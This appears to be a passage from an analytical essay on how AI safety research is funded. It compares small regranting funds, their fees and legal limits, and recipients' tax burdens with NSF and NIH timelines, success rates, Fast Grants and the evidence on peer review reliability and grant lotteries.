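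Legal complexity is also a problem inside a larger charity, and it helped persuade Caleb Parikh to leave the LTFF. He wrote that many of the grants that excited him most, including some for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy, also created the most legal risk for CEA. Many of these unusual grants took a disproportionate amount of time, although CEA could comfortably make most of the others. He understood that CEA was working on better procedures for the Transformative AI Fund.

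Lightcone Commons uses two legal entities to avoid some of these limits. A nonprofit handles charitable donations, and a limited liability company signs contracts with recipients who are not registered charities. If an individual's work qualifies as charitable, Lightcone Commons provides fiscal sponsorship, so funders who can only make charitable grants can support the work. Otherwise the money has to come from funders who can pay for non-charitable work, and they give up the tax deduction.

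### What the funders charge

Manifund asks donors to its regranting programme to contribute 5% to its operating budget. Across all the grants in its 2025 cycle, that would be about $100,000, or an average of $690 per grant. On a $5,000 grant, it is only $250, which at $100 an hour pays for two and a half hours to handle the agreement, the checks, the payment and any reports. The larger grants presumably subsidise the smaller ones.

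Lightcone Commons adds a 3% fee to each grant for the platform and a 2% fee for the evaluator whose recommendation the funder followed, so a $40,000 grant costs the funder $42,000. Funders pay the 3% even if they send the money themselves. Lightcone Commons gives discounts to funders who distribute large amounts, and it waived both fees for the LTFF. At the full rates, a $20 million round would bring in $600,000 for the platform and up to $400,000 for evaluators.

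The evaluators' pay depends on how much money they direct. An evaluator who directs $2 million gets $40,000, and one who directs $100,000 gets $2,000. If both spend 70 hours on their first round, which is about the minimum Habryka expects, the first earns roughly $570 an hour and the second roughly $29. This rewards evaluators for winning funders' trust, whether or not the projects turn out well.

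Lightspeed Grants, Habryka's 2023 programme, gives a better idea of what running a round costs, because he later described the work behind it. It distributed about $10 million, twice the amount it started with. Its five evaluators received $20,000 each, which together came to 1% of the money distributed. Running the round also took about eight months of staff time at Lightcone Infrastructure, a substantial part of it Habryka's. He took no salary but valued his time to the organisation at about $700,000 a year. At that rate, even if all eight months had been his, they would have been worth about $467,000.

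Habryka thought that running Lightspeed rounds again would be unsustainable without about $500,000 a year. With one $10 million round a year, that would be 5% of the money, the same as Lightcone Commons' standard charge today, or 6% if the evaluators' $100,000 were added. The percentage depends heavily on the size of the round, since much of the work stays the same whatever the amount distributed. $500,000 would have been 10% of the original $5 million.

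Lightspeed did not run again, and Habryka named funding for the organisers as one of the big obstacles. Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone it would pay only for work on LessWrong, an online forum, and later stopped paying for that too. A lawsuit from FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, also made it awkward to distribute millions of dollars. Donors who wanted to pay for grants did not necessarily want to pay for the work of making them, which may be why Lightcone Commons charges a fee.

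EA Funds also argues that giving through a fund saves money, because a shared system for checks, payments and reports makes each additional grant fairly cheap, whereas a donor acting alone pays nearly the full overhead every time. This is plausible for routine grants but less convincing for the unusual ones Parikh described, because each of those may need its own legal work.

Fiscal sponsors outside AI safety can charge much more. NumFOCUS, which sponsors open-source scientific software projects, adds a fee of 15% of a grant's direct costs. The fee helps pay for staff oversight, contracts, invoices, reimbursements, bookkeeping, tax forms and annual audits. A 5% fee is low partly because people who receive small grants do much of this work themselves.

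### How university overhead works

Universities call their overhead "indirect costs". These include buildings, electricity, libraries, computer networks, accounting and the staff who check that research follows the rules. One project's share of the heating bill is hard to measure, so each university negotiates a rate with the US government, usually for several years. The university divides the indirect costs of its research by its direct research costs, leaving out items such as expensive equipment and tuition, and the government reviews the figures. Large research universities often have rates between 50% and 70%.

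Suppose a project has $100,000 in direct costs, including $20,000 for expensive equipment, and the university's overhead rate is 60%. The rate applies only to the other $80,000, so overhead adds $48,000, which is 32% of the $148,000 total. If the funder will pay only $100,000 altogether, about $67,600 goes to direct costs and $32,400 to overhead.

In February 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, announced that it would pay only 15% for overhead on new and existing grants to universities. In the example, this would cut overhead from $48,000 to $12,000. NIH expected to save more than $4 billion a year and pointed out that many private foundations already paid 15% or less. Universities replied that foundations often let them charge some overhead costs directly to the project, and that they can accept low rates from foundations only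 because federal grants cover more of the shared costs.

States, universities and medical schools sued. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the cap, and an appeals court upheld her decision in January 2026. The case rested largely on a restriction that Congress had put in NIH's annual budget since 2018 to stop the agency from changing how it pays negotiated rates. Congress renewed the restriction for 2026. Judges also ruled against similar caps at the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense.

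Universities could therefore still charge NIH their negotiated rates in early 2026. But in August 2025, President Trump had ordered agencies to prefer institutions with lower rates when applications are otherwise equal. He had also told the White House budget office to revise the government-wide grant rules to limit overhead. None of this binds private funders, who can set any rate a university will accept.

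### The costs that move to the recipient

When a funder pays 5% for handling instead of 60%, recipients still have to cover some of the other costs themselves. Under Manifund's agreement, recipients are responsible for their own taxes, and the grant will not increase if tax turns out to be due. They also have to arrange their own insurance, equipment and accounts. Becker allowed for professional expenses in Long's grant, but not every applicant knows to ask for them.

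The budget below is for a six-month research stipend of $40,000. It assumes the recipient is single, lives in a US state without income tax, has no other income that year and pays tax as a self-employed person at 2026 rates. The prices of equipment, office space, accounting and insurance are rough guesses. The income tax figure leaves out a deduction for business income that might save about $300.

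| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Stipend | $40,000 |
| Laptop and software | −$2,500 |
| Desk in a shared office, at $250 a month | −$1,500 |
| Accountant | −$600 |
| Health insurance, at $500 a month | −$3,000 |
| Self-employment tax | −$5,000 |
| Federal income tax | −$1,400 |
| Left to live on | $26,000 |

This leaves about $4,300 a month. The largest deduction is self-employment tax, which pays for Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes for older people. Employers normally pay half, but self-employed people pay the full amount. If the recipient also earned $40,000 from a job in the other half of the year, the income tax on the stipend would rise from $1,400 to about $3,900.

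The tax treatment is uncertain. If the stipend counted as a fellowship requiring no services in return, the recipient might not owe self-employment tax, which would save $5,000. Other countries have different rules. In Australia, a full-time student's scholarship can be tax-free, but a grant for independent study may be taxable. One LTFF recipient in Brazil consulted a tax lawyer to find out how the grant would be taxed.

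An employee paid $40,000 over the same six months would take home about $33,800, assuming the employer provided the equipment and desk and the employee paid $600 towards health insurance. The independent researcher would need a grant of about $50,400 to take home the same amount. The university figures in the next table include an assumed 30% on top of salary for payroll taxes, insurance and other benefits. Universities usually charge this 30% as a direct cost before they add overhead.

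| Arrangement | Cost to the funder | Researcher takes home |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 grant with a 5% fee | $42,000 | $26,000 |
| $50,400 grant with a 5% fee | $52,900 | $33,800 |
| $40,000 university salary with 15% overhead | $59,800 | $33,800 |
| $40,000 university salary with 60% overhead | $83,200 | $33,800 |

A small grant is still the cheapest way to pay for somebody's time, even after the funder covers the costs an employer would. But the second and third rows differ by only $6,900, and university employees may also get pension contributions, paid leave and some protection if they lose their jobs. The saving is large only when compared with a university that charges 60% overhead, and much of that money goes to buildings and administration. Somebody who reads papers and runs experiments on rented computers may not need these, but a researcher who needs a secure laboratory or an ethics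 board would have to find one elsewhere.

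## How do academic grants compare in time and effort?

University researchers who work on AI safety can also apply for government grants, which are usually larger than small, fast grants and take much longer to get. In the United States, the natural comparisons are the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of science, including computing, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest funder of science. When people complain about slow grants, they usually mean the NIH's.

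### An NSF grant from idea to payment

Suppose a computer scientist has an idea in January 2026 and spends two months writing a proposal, which her university submits to the NSF at the end of February. NSF staff first check that it fits the call and contains enough to review, and send it back if it doesn't. Outside experts then read it. Monmouth University's guide for applicants, *The National Science Foundation (Special Edition of The Grant Advocate)*, describes reviewers who each read five to fifteen proposals, often over two weeks, and then meet to sort them into four grades, from "highly competitive" to "not recommended".

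The panel only advises NSF staff, who decide which projects to fund. They may also consider whether a project takes a different approach from others NSF funds or builds capacity in a new field. According to NSF's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023), panels alone reviewed about 69% of proposals that year, with an average of 3.8 reviewers each. In late 2025, NSF lowered the minimum number of outside reviewers to two.

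NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* gives an average of 6.49 months from submission to decision in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 5.87 months the year before. The target is six months. At the 2025 average, the computer scientist would get her answer in mid-September. Her university would then have to accept the award and open an account for it, so she could start spending the money about nine months after she started writing the proposal.

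NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals in the 2025 fiscal year and funded 8,377 (19%), according to its *Budget, Performance and Financial Reporting*. The year before, it funded about 11,000 out of 40,000, or more than a quarter. At a 19% chance per proposal, a researcher who submits three has a 47% chance of winning at least one grant. Submitting them one after another would take about 19 months of waiting, plus the time spent writing.

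The averages for 2025 may be too optimistic for people applying now. *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that NSF made 2,179 awards between October 2025 and 5 July 2026, compared with an average of 5,865 over the same period in the 2021 to 2024 fiscal years. Awards from the part of NSF that funds computer science fell proportionally less, from an average of 838 to 474. Agarwal works for the Association of American Universities, which lobbies for research funding.

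One university told Agarwal's association that its successful proposals now waited an average of 395 days. With that delay, the computer scientist would hear back in late March 2027. Another university described a researcher whom NSF had told to expect two grants in spring 2025. Neither arrived, and the researcher had to let go of a senior postdoc and a full-time staff member.

NSF aims to give 75% of applicants a decision within six months, according to FASEB's *Washington Update* (2026), a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. One obstacle is finding reviewers for small research communities and fast-changing technologies, and AI safety involves both.

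### An NIH grant from idea to payment

NIH's standard grant, the R01, usually supports a laboratory for several years. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that wants NIH to move faster, estimates that an R01 application takes more than three months to write and the grant takes another 8 to 20 months to receive, so the whole process takes from about 11 months to almost two years.

Much of this time is spent waiting for meetings. A committee made up mostly of scientists from outside the government does the first review. These committees typically meet three times a year for a day or two, so the first review starts about four months after submission. An advisory council at one of NIH's institutes then does a second review. Even the R21, a smaller grant for risky early ideas, goes through much the same steps and takes at least nine months.

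The odds of winning an R01 fell sharply in 2025. *NIH Support for Early Stage Investigators in FYs 2024 and 2025* (NIH, 2026) reports that 1,144 of the 6,065 early-career researchers who applied for new R01-type grants got one, or 19%. The success rate was 10% for researchers who had never held a major NIH grant but were too far into their careers to count as early-stage. The total number of R01 winners fell from 7,720 to 5,885 in one year, according to *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a summary by AONL, an organisation for nursing leaders.

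These rates count people, many of whom submit more than one application, so the chance for a single application is lower. A blogger who follows NIH closely quotes NIH's figure of 13.0% for R01-type applications, down from 18.7% in 2024, in a post on the same page as *NIH Fellowship awards for FY2025 by race* (2026).

NIH spent slightly more on research projects in 2025 than in 2024, so a smaller budget does not explain the fall. NIH (2026), on its funding blog, mentions a rise in applications and a change in how it pays. NIH used to pay for most grants one year at a time. From June 2025, it had to spend half of its remaining money for new and renewed project grants on awards paid in full upfront. A five-year grant of $500,000 a year then takes $2.5 million from the current budget, enough to cover the first year of five such grants. Because the grant's later years are already paid for, some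 money should become available again in those years.

The Transmitter's *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025* quotes Joshua Jacobs, a biomedical engineer at Columbia University whose proposal reviewers had put in the top 7%. He thought that ranking would surely have won funding in earlier years, and he didn't know whether to close projects or write more applications. The shortage continued into 2026, when APS News (2026) reported in April that NIH had made about 10,000 awards so far that year, compared with about 18,000 by the same point in previous years.

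### What it costs to apply

*On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013), the best-known study of the work behind these applications, surveyed researchers who had applied to Australia's main funder of health research in 2012. New proposals took an average of 38 working days to prepare, and resubmitted ones took 28. The study estimated that the 3,727 proposals the funder received that year took 550 working years to prepare and cost A$66 million in salaries.

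About one proposal in five succeeded, so applicants collectively did roughly nine months of work for each grant awarded. Researchers who spent longer on a proposal were not more likely to win. This does not prove that the extra days were useless, because the figures rely on people's memories of their time use, and weaker applicants may have worked longer to compensate for their weaknesses.

In theory, much of the extra work would be wasted. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) treats a funding round as a contest. Each researcher has an idea and decides how much work to put into the proposal, and the funder pays for the strongest proposals. In the model, a strong proposal is easier to write about a good idea, so proposals help the funder find good ideas. But the funder has little use for the proposals once it has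 chosen, so the work that went into them is lost, including the work of researchers who win nothing, apart from what they all learn by writing.

Suppose 100 researchers with equally good ideas compete for 20 awards, and each award makes possible extra research worth 200 working days. Each researcher has a one-in-five chance of winning, so applying is worth 40 days on average, and it makes sense to spend up to 40 days on the proposal. Anyone who works less than the others ranks lower, which pushes everyone towards that limit. If they each spend 38 days, like the Australian researchers, they use 3,800 days in total to win awards worth 4,000 days.

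| Type of round | Days per applicant | Days spent by all 100 | Value of the 20 awards | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long proposals | 38 | 3,800 | 4,000 | 200 |
| Long proposals, when careers depend on winning | 55 | 5,500 | 4,000 | −1,500 |
| Half-day form | 0.5 | 50 | 4,000 | 3,950 |
| Half-day form that leads to choices worth 25% less | 0.5 | 50 | 3,000 | 2,950 |

In the second row, researchers also want a grant for the promotion or prestige it brings, so they put more work into their proposals than the research alone would justify. Gross and Bergstrom found that in this case a funding programme with few awards could do more harm than good.

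Real ideas differ in quality, and people with very good ones usually keep more of the benefit than this example suggests. Even so, Gross and Bergstrom found that when a funder can pay for only a few proposals, the wasted effort could be comparable to the value of the research. They suggested either drawing lots among proposals that meet a certain standard, which removes the reason to keep polishing them, or funding people based on their past work. Regrantors come close to funding past work when they back somebody they know to be good, but this does little for people just starting out.

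In the last row's example, a short form can be worthwhile even if it leads to somewhat worse choices, because the awards would have to lose almost all their value before long proposals became the better option. But a short form limits only the time people spend on the form. If winning depends on being known to a regrantor, applicants may put the effort into conferences and introductions instead, and nobody has measured how much time that takes.

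### Fast Grants

The largest recent test of a short application form was Fast Grants, a program started during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, scientists who wanted to study the virus were waiting to hear whether they could use their existing grants for it. *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023) reports that Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen agreed in a five-minute call to do something about the delay. They launched the program with the bioengineer Patrick Hsu about 10 days after having the idea.

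The three founders described the programme in an essay for Future (2021), an online magazine run by the investment firm a16z. They designed the application to take less than 30 minutes. Only scientists who ran their own laboratories or research programmes and already worked on COVID-19 could apply. The founders expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 serious ones within a week.

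Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, reviewed more than 6,000 applications over the life of the programme. At least three reviewers read every funded application, but they didn't all have to agree. The founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers strongly supported. The first grants went out within 48 hours. Later rounds took about two weeks, often because reviewers had to look more closely at earlier results.

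Fast Grants raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants of $10,000 to $500,000, averaging about $190,000. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University hosted the programme and charged a fee of less than 3%. Recipients had to publish their papers openly and send a one-paragraph progress update each month, but they could move the money to any other COVID-19 research.

The founders estimate that each reviewer worked 20 to 40 hours in total. Across all reviewers, that is four to eight minutes for each of the 6,000 applications. About 4% of applications succeeded, much worse odds than at NSF or NIH, but a rejected applicant lost only half an hour. If every application took that long, applicants spent about a day and a half in total for each grant awarded, compared with about 170 days in Australia. This comparison somewhat overstates Fast Grants' advantage, because its applicants had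 already planned their research and often started it.

Even this money did not always arrive in days. Borthwick (2022), in *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*, reports that Jonathan Maguire, a Toronto professor who wanted to study COVID-19 in children, applied on 6 April 2020, got approval on 16 April and received the money on 20 April. Two weeks is still faster than a standard NSF proposal, which would have spent months in review.

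One funded team, at Yale, showed that saliva tests could work as well as nasal swabs. The largest grant went to a trial of existing drugs led by Edward Mills at McMaster University. The trial found that fluvoxamine, a common antidepressant, cut hospital admissions by up to 30%. But the founders were disappointed that few of the US drug trials they funded took place, typically because university ethics boards were slow to approve them, even when the money arrived in two days.

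The founders later surveyed the recipients:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The work would not have happened without the grant | 64% |
| The grant sped up the work by a few months | 32% |
| They spend more than a quarter of their time on grant applications | 57% |
| They would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely | 78% |
| Their research would become more ambitious with such freedom | 81% |
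| They would pursue more ideas that others consider unlikely | 44% |

The essay doesn't state how many of the roughly 260 grant recipients answered the survey. Those who did had just received money from the people asking the questions, and the survey left out the thousands of applicants Fast Grants had turned down. The answers about what recipients would do if they could spend their money freely are also predictions, and people may overestimate how bold they would be.

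The 57% figure is the most believable, because it describes what people already do. It is roughly consistent with surveys cited by FAS, in which scientists spent 44% of their research time on administration, about half of it (22% of their research time) before winning a grant. The 64% figure is weaker, and the founders themselves thought that most recipients might have found the money eventually. Their best guess was that Fast Grants sped up some quite important work by about six months.

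Holmes and Rubin (2022), in *Not so fast with fast funding*, argue that fast funding is unlikely to make science more creative or efficient and that it reduces equity and transparency. The founders' own account partly supports the concern about equity. They were unapologetic about putting speed ahead of fairness. They had expected to find good work outside the most famous universities, and reviewers did not formally score an applicant's institution, but a large share of the grants still went to the top twenty universities. However, many of the winners at those universities had little or no other funding for the work.

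David Peterson, a sociologist at Purdue University who studies scientific organisations, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that such approaches could be useful in limited ways, but he doubted they would change science more broadly and didn't think they should. Scientists had complained to him that some technology donors didn't understand how different fields work. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, welcomed the experiments but said that efforts to improve science usually lack good evidence on whether they worked. Fast Grants showed that quick decisions are possible, but their quality is unclear because it did not compare its choices with those of a slower panel.

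### Public agencies can be fast too

NSF has its own fast grants. RAPID awards are for urgent research, such as collecting data after an earthquake, and EAGER awards are for early, untested ideas that could change a field. Congress allows NSF to decide on both without outside reviewers. *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says the money usually arrives in less than a month, compared with 9 to 12 months for typical federal grants.

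In 2020, NSF made more than 800 pandemic-related grants, almost all of them through these programmes. They totalled $140 million, more than twice what Fast Grants raised. NSF's pandemic grants peaked in May 2020, four months before NIH's. NIH spent about ten times as much on the pandemic, but Congress requires it to use outside reviewers for most of its grants. IFP thinks logistics explain much of the difference in speed. NSF staff can walk down the hall to ask a colleague, whereas outside reviewers have other jobs, live in different time zones and get little or no pay.

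NIH's RADx-Tech programme, which helped companies produce COVID-19 tests, kept outside review and still took only 35 days on average to fund a successful application. Its reviewers worked 40-hour weeks for little or no pay, which people may do in a pandemic but probably not every year.

RAPID awards now go up to $300,000 for one year and EAGER awards up to $400,000 for two, according to Monmouth University. Both limits include university overhead. At a 60% overhead rate, a $300,000 award leaves as little as $187,500 for research, which is still more than most small AI safety grants.

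NSF makes little use of this power, though. When it launched the two programmes in 2009, its director urged staff to spend up to 5% of their budgets on them. *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation* (Lang 2024) found that the programmes' share had not reached 3% even in 2020 and has since declined. David Lang runs a charity that makes small science grants, so he has an interest in the model. He also cites a 2013 evaluation of an earlier NSF programme for small, fast grants, which judged that about one grant in ten had led to transformative results and that NSF staff had used the programme too little.

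### What the slow process provides

Academic grants involve long applications and long waits, but they usually provide more money and last longer than small grants. The average NSF award is about $260,000, according to Monmouth University, which is about six times the LTFF's average. An R01 can support a laboratory for years. A grant's length can also affect what people choose to study. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) found that longer grants made academics more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure.

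Government grants also pay to train researchers. NSF estimates that it directly supported about 357,600 people in the 2024 fiscal year, including students and postdocs. Universities employ the researchers, provide laboratories and can sometimes cover gaps between grants, although Agarwal reports that many are running out of money for this.

Fast Grants depended on universities and slower funders. It funded only people who already had a laboratory or research programme, so most of what they needed had already been paid for. A quick grant can also produce the evidence that a slower funder wants to see. After its Fast Grant, Maguire's study won a grant from Canada's national health research agency, as did work by John Bell, a cancer researcher in Ottawa who used his Fast Grant to collect early data for a COVID-19 vaccine.

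NSF's formal process lets researchers apply without knowing anyone there and propose subjects it hasn't asked for. In 2025, NSF money went to 1,621 institutions. But people without an institution generally can't apply, and many recipients of small AI safety grants don't have one.

NSF applicants also get written comments from the reviewers, even if their proposals are rejected. NSF collected 197,242 reviews in fiscal year 2025, about four and a half per proposal. Several experts' opinions can be useful to a new researcher, and a regrantor who spends a few hours a month on grants can't provide them for every applicant.

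### Formal AI safety programmes

Some AI safety funders work more like NSF than like a regrantor. The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with more than $10 million from AI companies and charities. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists 11 recipients chosen from more than 100 proposals. They received over $5 million in total, an average of at least $450,000 each. The fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and announced the winners after June 2025, so the process took at least half a year, including time to write proposals. The Forum took over the fund after June 2025 because the institute running it decided to close. The fund plans to spend its remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

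The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, runs the Alignment Project with several partners. The project offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million for research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as people intend. The first round opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. The institute announced 60 projects in February 2026, about five months after the deadline, and planned to open a second round that summer.

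Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, accepted proposals for its 2026 trustworthy AI programme until 17 May. It offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones, over one to three years.

| Programme | Size of grant | Time taken | Share of applications funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants (BlueDot) | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days to a decision | No figure |
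| Fast Grants, 2020 | $10,000–$500,000 | 2 days to a decision, later about 2 weeks | About 4% |
| NSF RAPID | Up to $300,000 | Usually less than a month to funding | No figure |
| Alignment Project, first round | £50,000–£1 million | About 5 months from deadline to announcement | No figure |
| AI Safety Fund, 2025 awards | At least $450,000 on average | At least 6 months from call to announcement | Less than 11% |
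| Standard NSF grant, 2025 | About $260,000 on average | 6.5 months to a decision | 19% |
| NIH R01, 2025 | Usually several years of funding | 8–20 months to funding | 13% |

The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project are therefore closer to NSF in speed than to BlueDot. They also waste effort in the same way when few applicants win. If each of the AI Safety Fund's 100 or more applicants spent 10 working days on a proposal, together they spent at least 90 working days for each grant awarded. That may be reasonable for a $450,000 grant, but it would make little sense for a $10,000 grant, which might pay for only a month or two of one person's work.

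## Does lighter review choose worse projects?

Lighter review can choose worse projects only if fuller review chooses better ones, which is surprisingly hard to show. Most of the evidence comes from studies of NIH grants, which have produced many papers and whose proposals have been scored by panels for decades. None of these studies covers small AI safety grants, so the findings apply only to the extent that the two kinds of funding are similar.

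### How well panels predict results

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of 137,215 NIH R01 grants, funded between 1980 and 2008, with what the grants produced. NIH converts scores into percentiles, where lower is better, and mostly funds applications in that order. To test whether panels add anything to what a CV already shows, Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers, citations, grants, degrees, experience and institution.

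Among applicants with similar backgrounds, a score about 10 points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations. The difference was larger for rare successes, with 19% fewer papers in the most-cited 1% of their year and about 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. This suggests that careful review helps most with the projects that matter most to funders hoping for a few big successes.

Fang and colleagues (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-analysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, since NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in output. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant that ended up in the top half for citations would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% if NIH had chosen at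 random. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because a score that is nearly useless for judging one grant can still improve the average of several hundred. Fang and colleagues' own figures imply about 96 fewer citations for a grant that scored 10 points worse, a large difference given that the median grant had about 128. Some of that difference probably arises because newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations.

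These numbers don't apply directly to a small AI safety fund. Both analyses cover only funded NIH grants, so they don't show how the rejected applicants would have done. NIH's applicants were mostly scientists with laboratories and long publication records, whereas many applicants for small grants have neither. Papers and citations are also a poor measure of what a career change or a conference trip achieves.

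### How far reviewers agree

A panel's verdict is worth less if another panel would have reached a different one. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications using NIH's own procedure. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes one of the researchers, who was surprised that each reviewer was consistent but that reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score.

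Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer together, but it didn't make different panels agree. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers' scores was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them.

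However, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, NIH had funded all of these proposals, either immediately or after revision, so the reviewers were separating good proposals from excellent ones and had no bad ones to catch. But another experiment, with 412 scientists and 48 proposals, half of which NIH had rejected, also found low agreement.

Reviewers seem to agree more about weak proposals. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund poorer applications 81–82% of the time, but only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Reviewers' expertise made almost no difference. Part of the gap comes from the scale, because the "don't fund" range was much wider than the "fund" range, so two reviewers' scores could more easily both fall in it.

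The largest recent study suggests that extra reviewers help more than extra depth. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. For a single review it was between 0.18 and 0.29. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.25, this gives:

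| Independent reviews | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.75 |

Researchers commonly call 0.75 "good", and the four funders would have needed between 8 and 14 reviewers to reach it. Reviewers with an in-depth role disagreed about 6% less than other panel members, while hand-picked subject experts disagreed about 15% more. So a funder with four hours to review an application would probably do better to have two people read it for two hours each than one person for four.

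Not every funder has this problem. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that the experts who assessed proposals for a European Union research programme, usually in groups of three, agreed very closely even before they met to discuss them. But agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right, since people with the same training can miss the same flaw. Reviewers who disagree may also each have noticed something real. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* quotes an earlier survey of the research that called peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

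These studies weaken the case that a small fund loses much by skipping panel review, but they don't show that one quick reader chooses as well as a panel. The reviewers in the studies read full proposals, and a hurried reader may be even less reliable. But a regrantor who has watched somebody work for a year has evidence that no NIH reviewer gets, and none of the studies tested how much that evidence helps.

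### Drawing lots

Gross and Bergstrom proposed their lottery to save applicants effort, and it would also suit a funder whose reviewers can spot weak proposals but can't rank good ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers pick out the top 20% of proposals, from which NIH could choose by lottery or according to its own priorities. They note that New Zealand's Health Research Council had already moved to a lottery for its Explorer Grants, but that doesn't show whether the lottery chose better or worse projects.

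A lottery could help settle the question if the funder also kept the reviewers' scores. Because winners would be chosen at random, comparing them with the losers a few years later would show what the money had achieved. Comparing high-scoring winners with low-scoring ones would show whether the scores had predicted how well projects turned out. A small AI safety fund could run a lottery among its borderline applications, which would also save some of the time spent arguing about them.

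The argument against is that a fund would throw away information when one evaluator has a strong reason to support a project. The LTFF had such a case among its grants from May 2023 to March 2024, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites for people entering AI safety, asked for $99,330. The manager in charge was strongly in favour, but two others who looked at it closely weren't convinced. The managers voted, and the grant passed. The LTFF generally leaned towards funding when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, because it thought hits were more likely among such projects than among those that everybody mildly liked.

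This is a reasonable policy for a fund that wants hits. It is the opposite of averaging many scores, so the reliability figures above are little help in judging how well it works.

### What is a longer review worth?

In an invented example, a fund receives 100 proposals for $30,000 each. Ten would produce $300,000 of value and the other 90 would produce nothing. After a quick review, the fund pays for nine good projects and 40 bad ones. A long review would pick the same nine but only 20 bad ones. But if the long review takes months, some good applicants may take other jobs while they wait.

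| Type of review | Good projects | Bad projects | Cost of grants | Value | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look | 9 | 40 | $1.47M | $2.70M | $1.23M |
| Long review | 9 | 20 | $0.87M | $2.70M | $1.83M |
| Long review, and three good applicants leave | 6 | 20 | $0.78M | $1.80M | $1.02M |

The long review saves $600,000 in bad grants, or $6,000 per proposal. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 60 hours of an evaluator's time on each one, which is plenty. But if each applicant also spends 10 more days on a longer application, at about $320 a day (the rate of a $40,000 six-month stipend), their time is worth $320,000 in total. Subtracting that leaves $2,800 per proposal for the evaluators.

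Losing good applicants is more expensive, at $270,000 in net value for each one who leaves. The long review is still slightly better if two leave, but worse if three do. This assumes that their projects never happen. If another funder pays for them, little is lost.

The answer also depends on whether the fund is short of money. Suppose it has only $870,000, enough for 29 grants. After a light review, it would have to choose 29 of its 49 favourites more or less at random, and about five would be good. The net value would be roughly $730,000, compared with $1.83 million for the long review. Light review makes more sense when money is plentiful and evaluators are scarce, both of which were true in 2026.

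Suppose instead that each good project is worth $3 million, which is closer to what hits-based funders hope for. The long review still saves only $600,000, about 2% of the total. But if it found the tenth good project, it would gain almost $3 million, and if it drove away one good applicant, it would lose as much. The number of failures hardly matters for such a fund. Li and Agha's results suggest that careful review is somewhat better at finding hits, but nobody knows whether this is true for $30,000 AI safety grants, or whether the advantage outweighs the delay.

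### Projects that do harm

In the example, the worst a project can do is waste $30,000. Some AI safety projects could do more damage than that. If one project that does more than $210,000 of harm passes the quick look but would have failed the long review, the long review is the better choice, even after three good applicants have left.

The LTFF gave two researchers $40,000 to turn their work on steering language models into academic papers. It worried that better steering, though it might make AI systems safer, might also make them more commercially useful and speed up the development of more powerful ones. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager, thought the fund was probably right to make the grant, but wrote that he and his colleagues often found such cases hard to reason about. The managers have also told donors that they can't strongly assure them that all of the fund's work does more good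 than harm.

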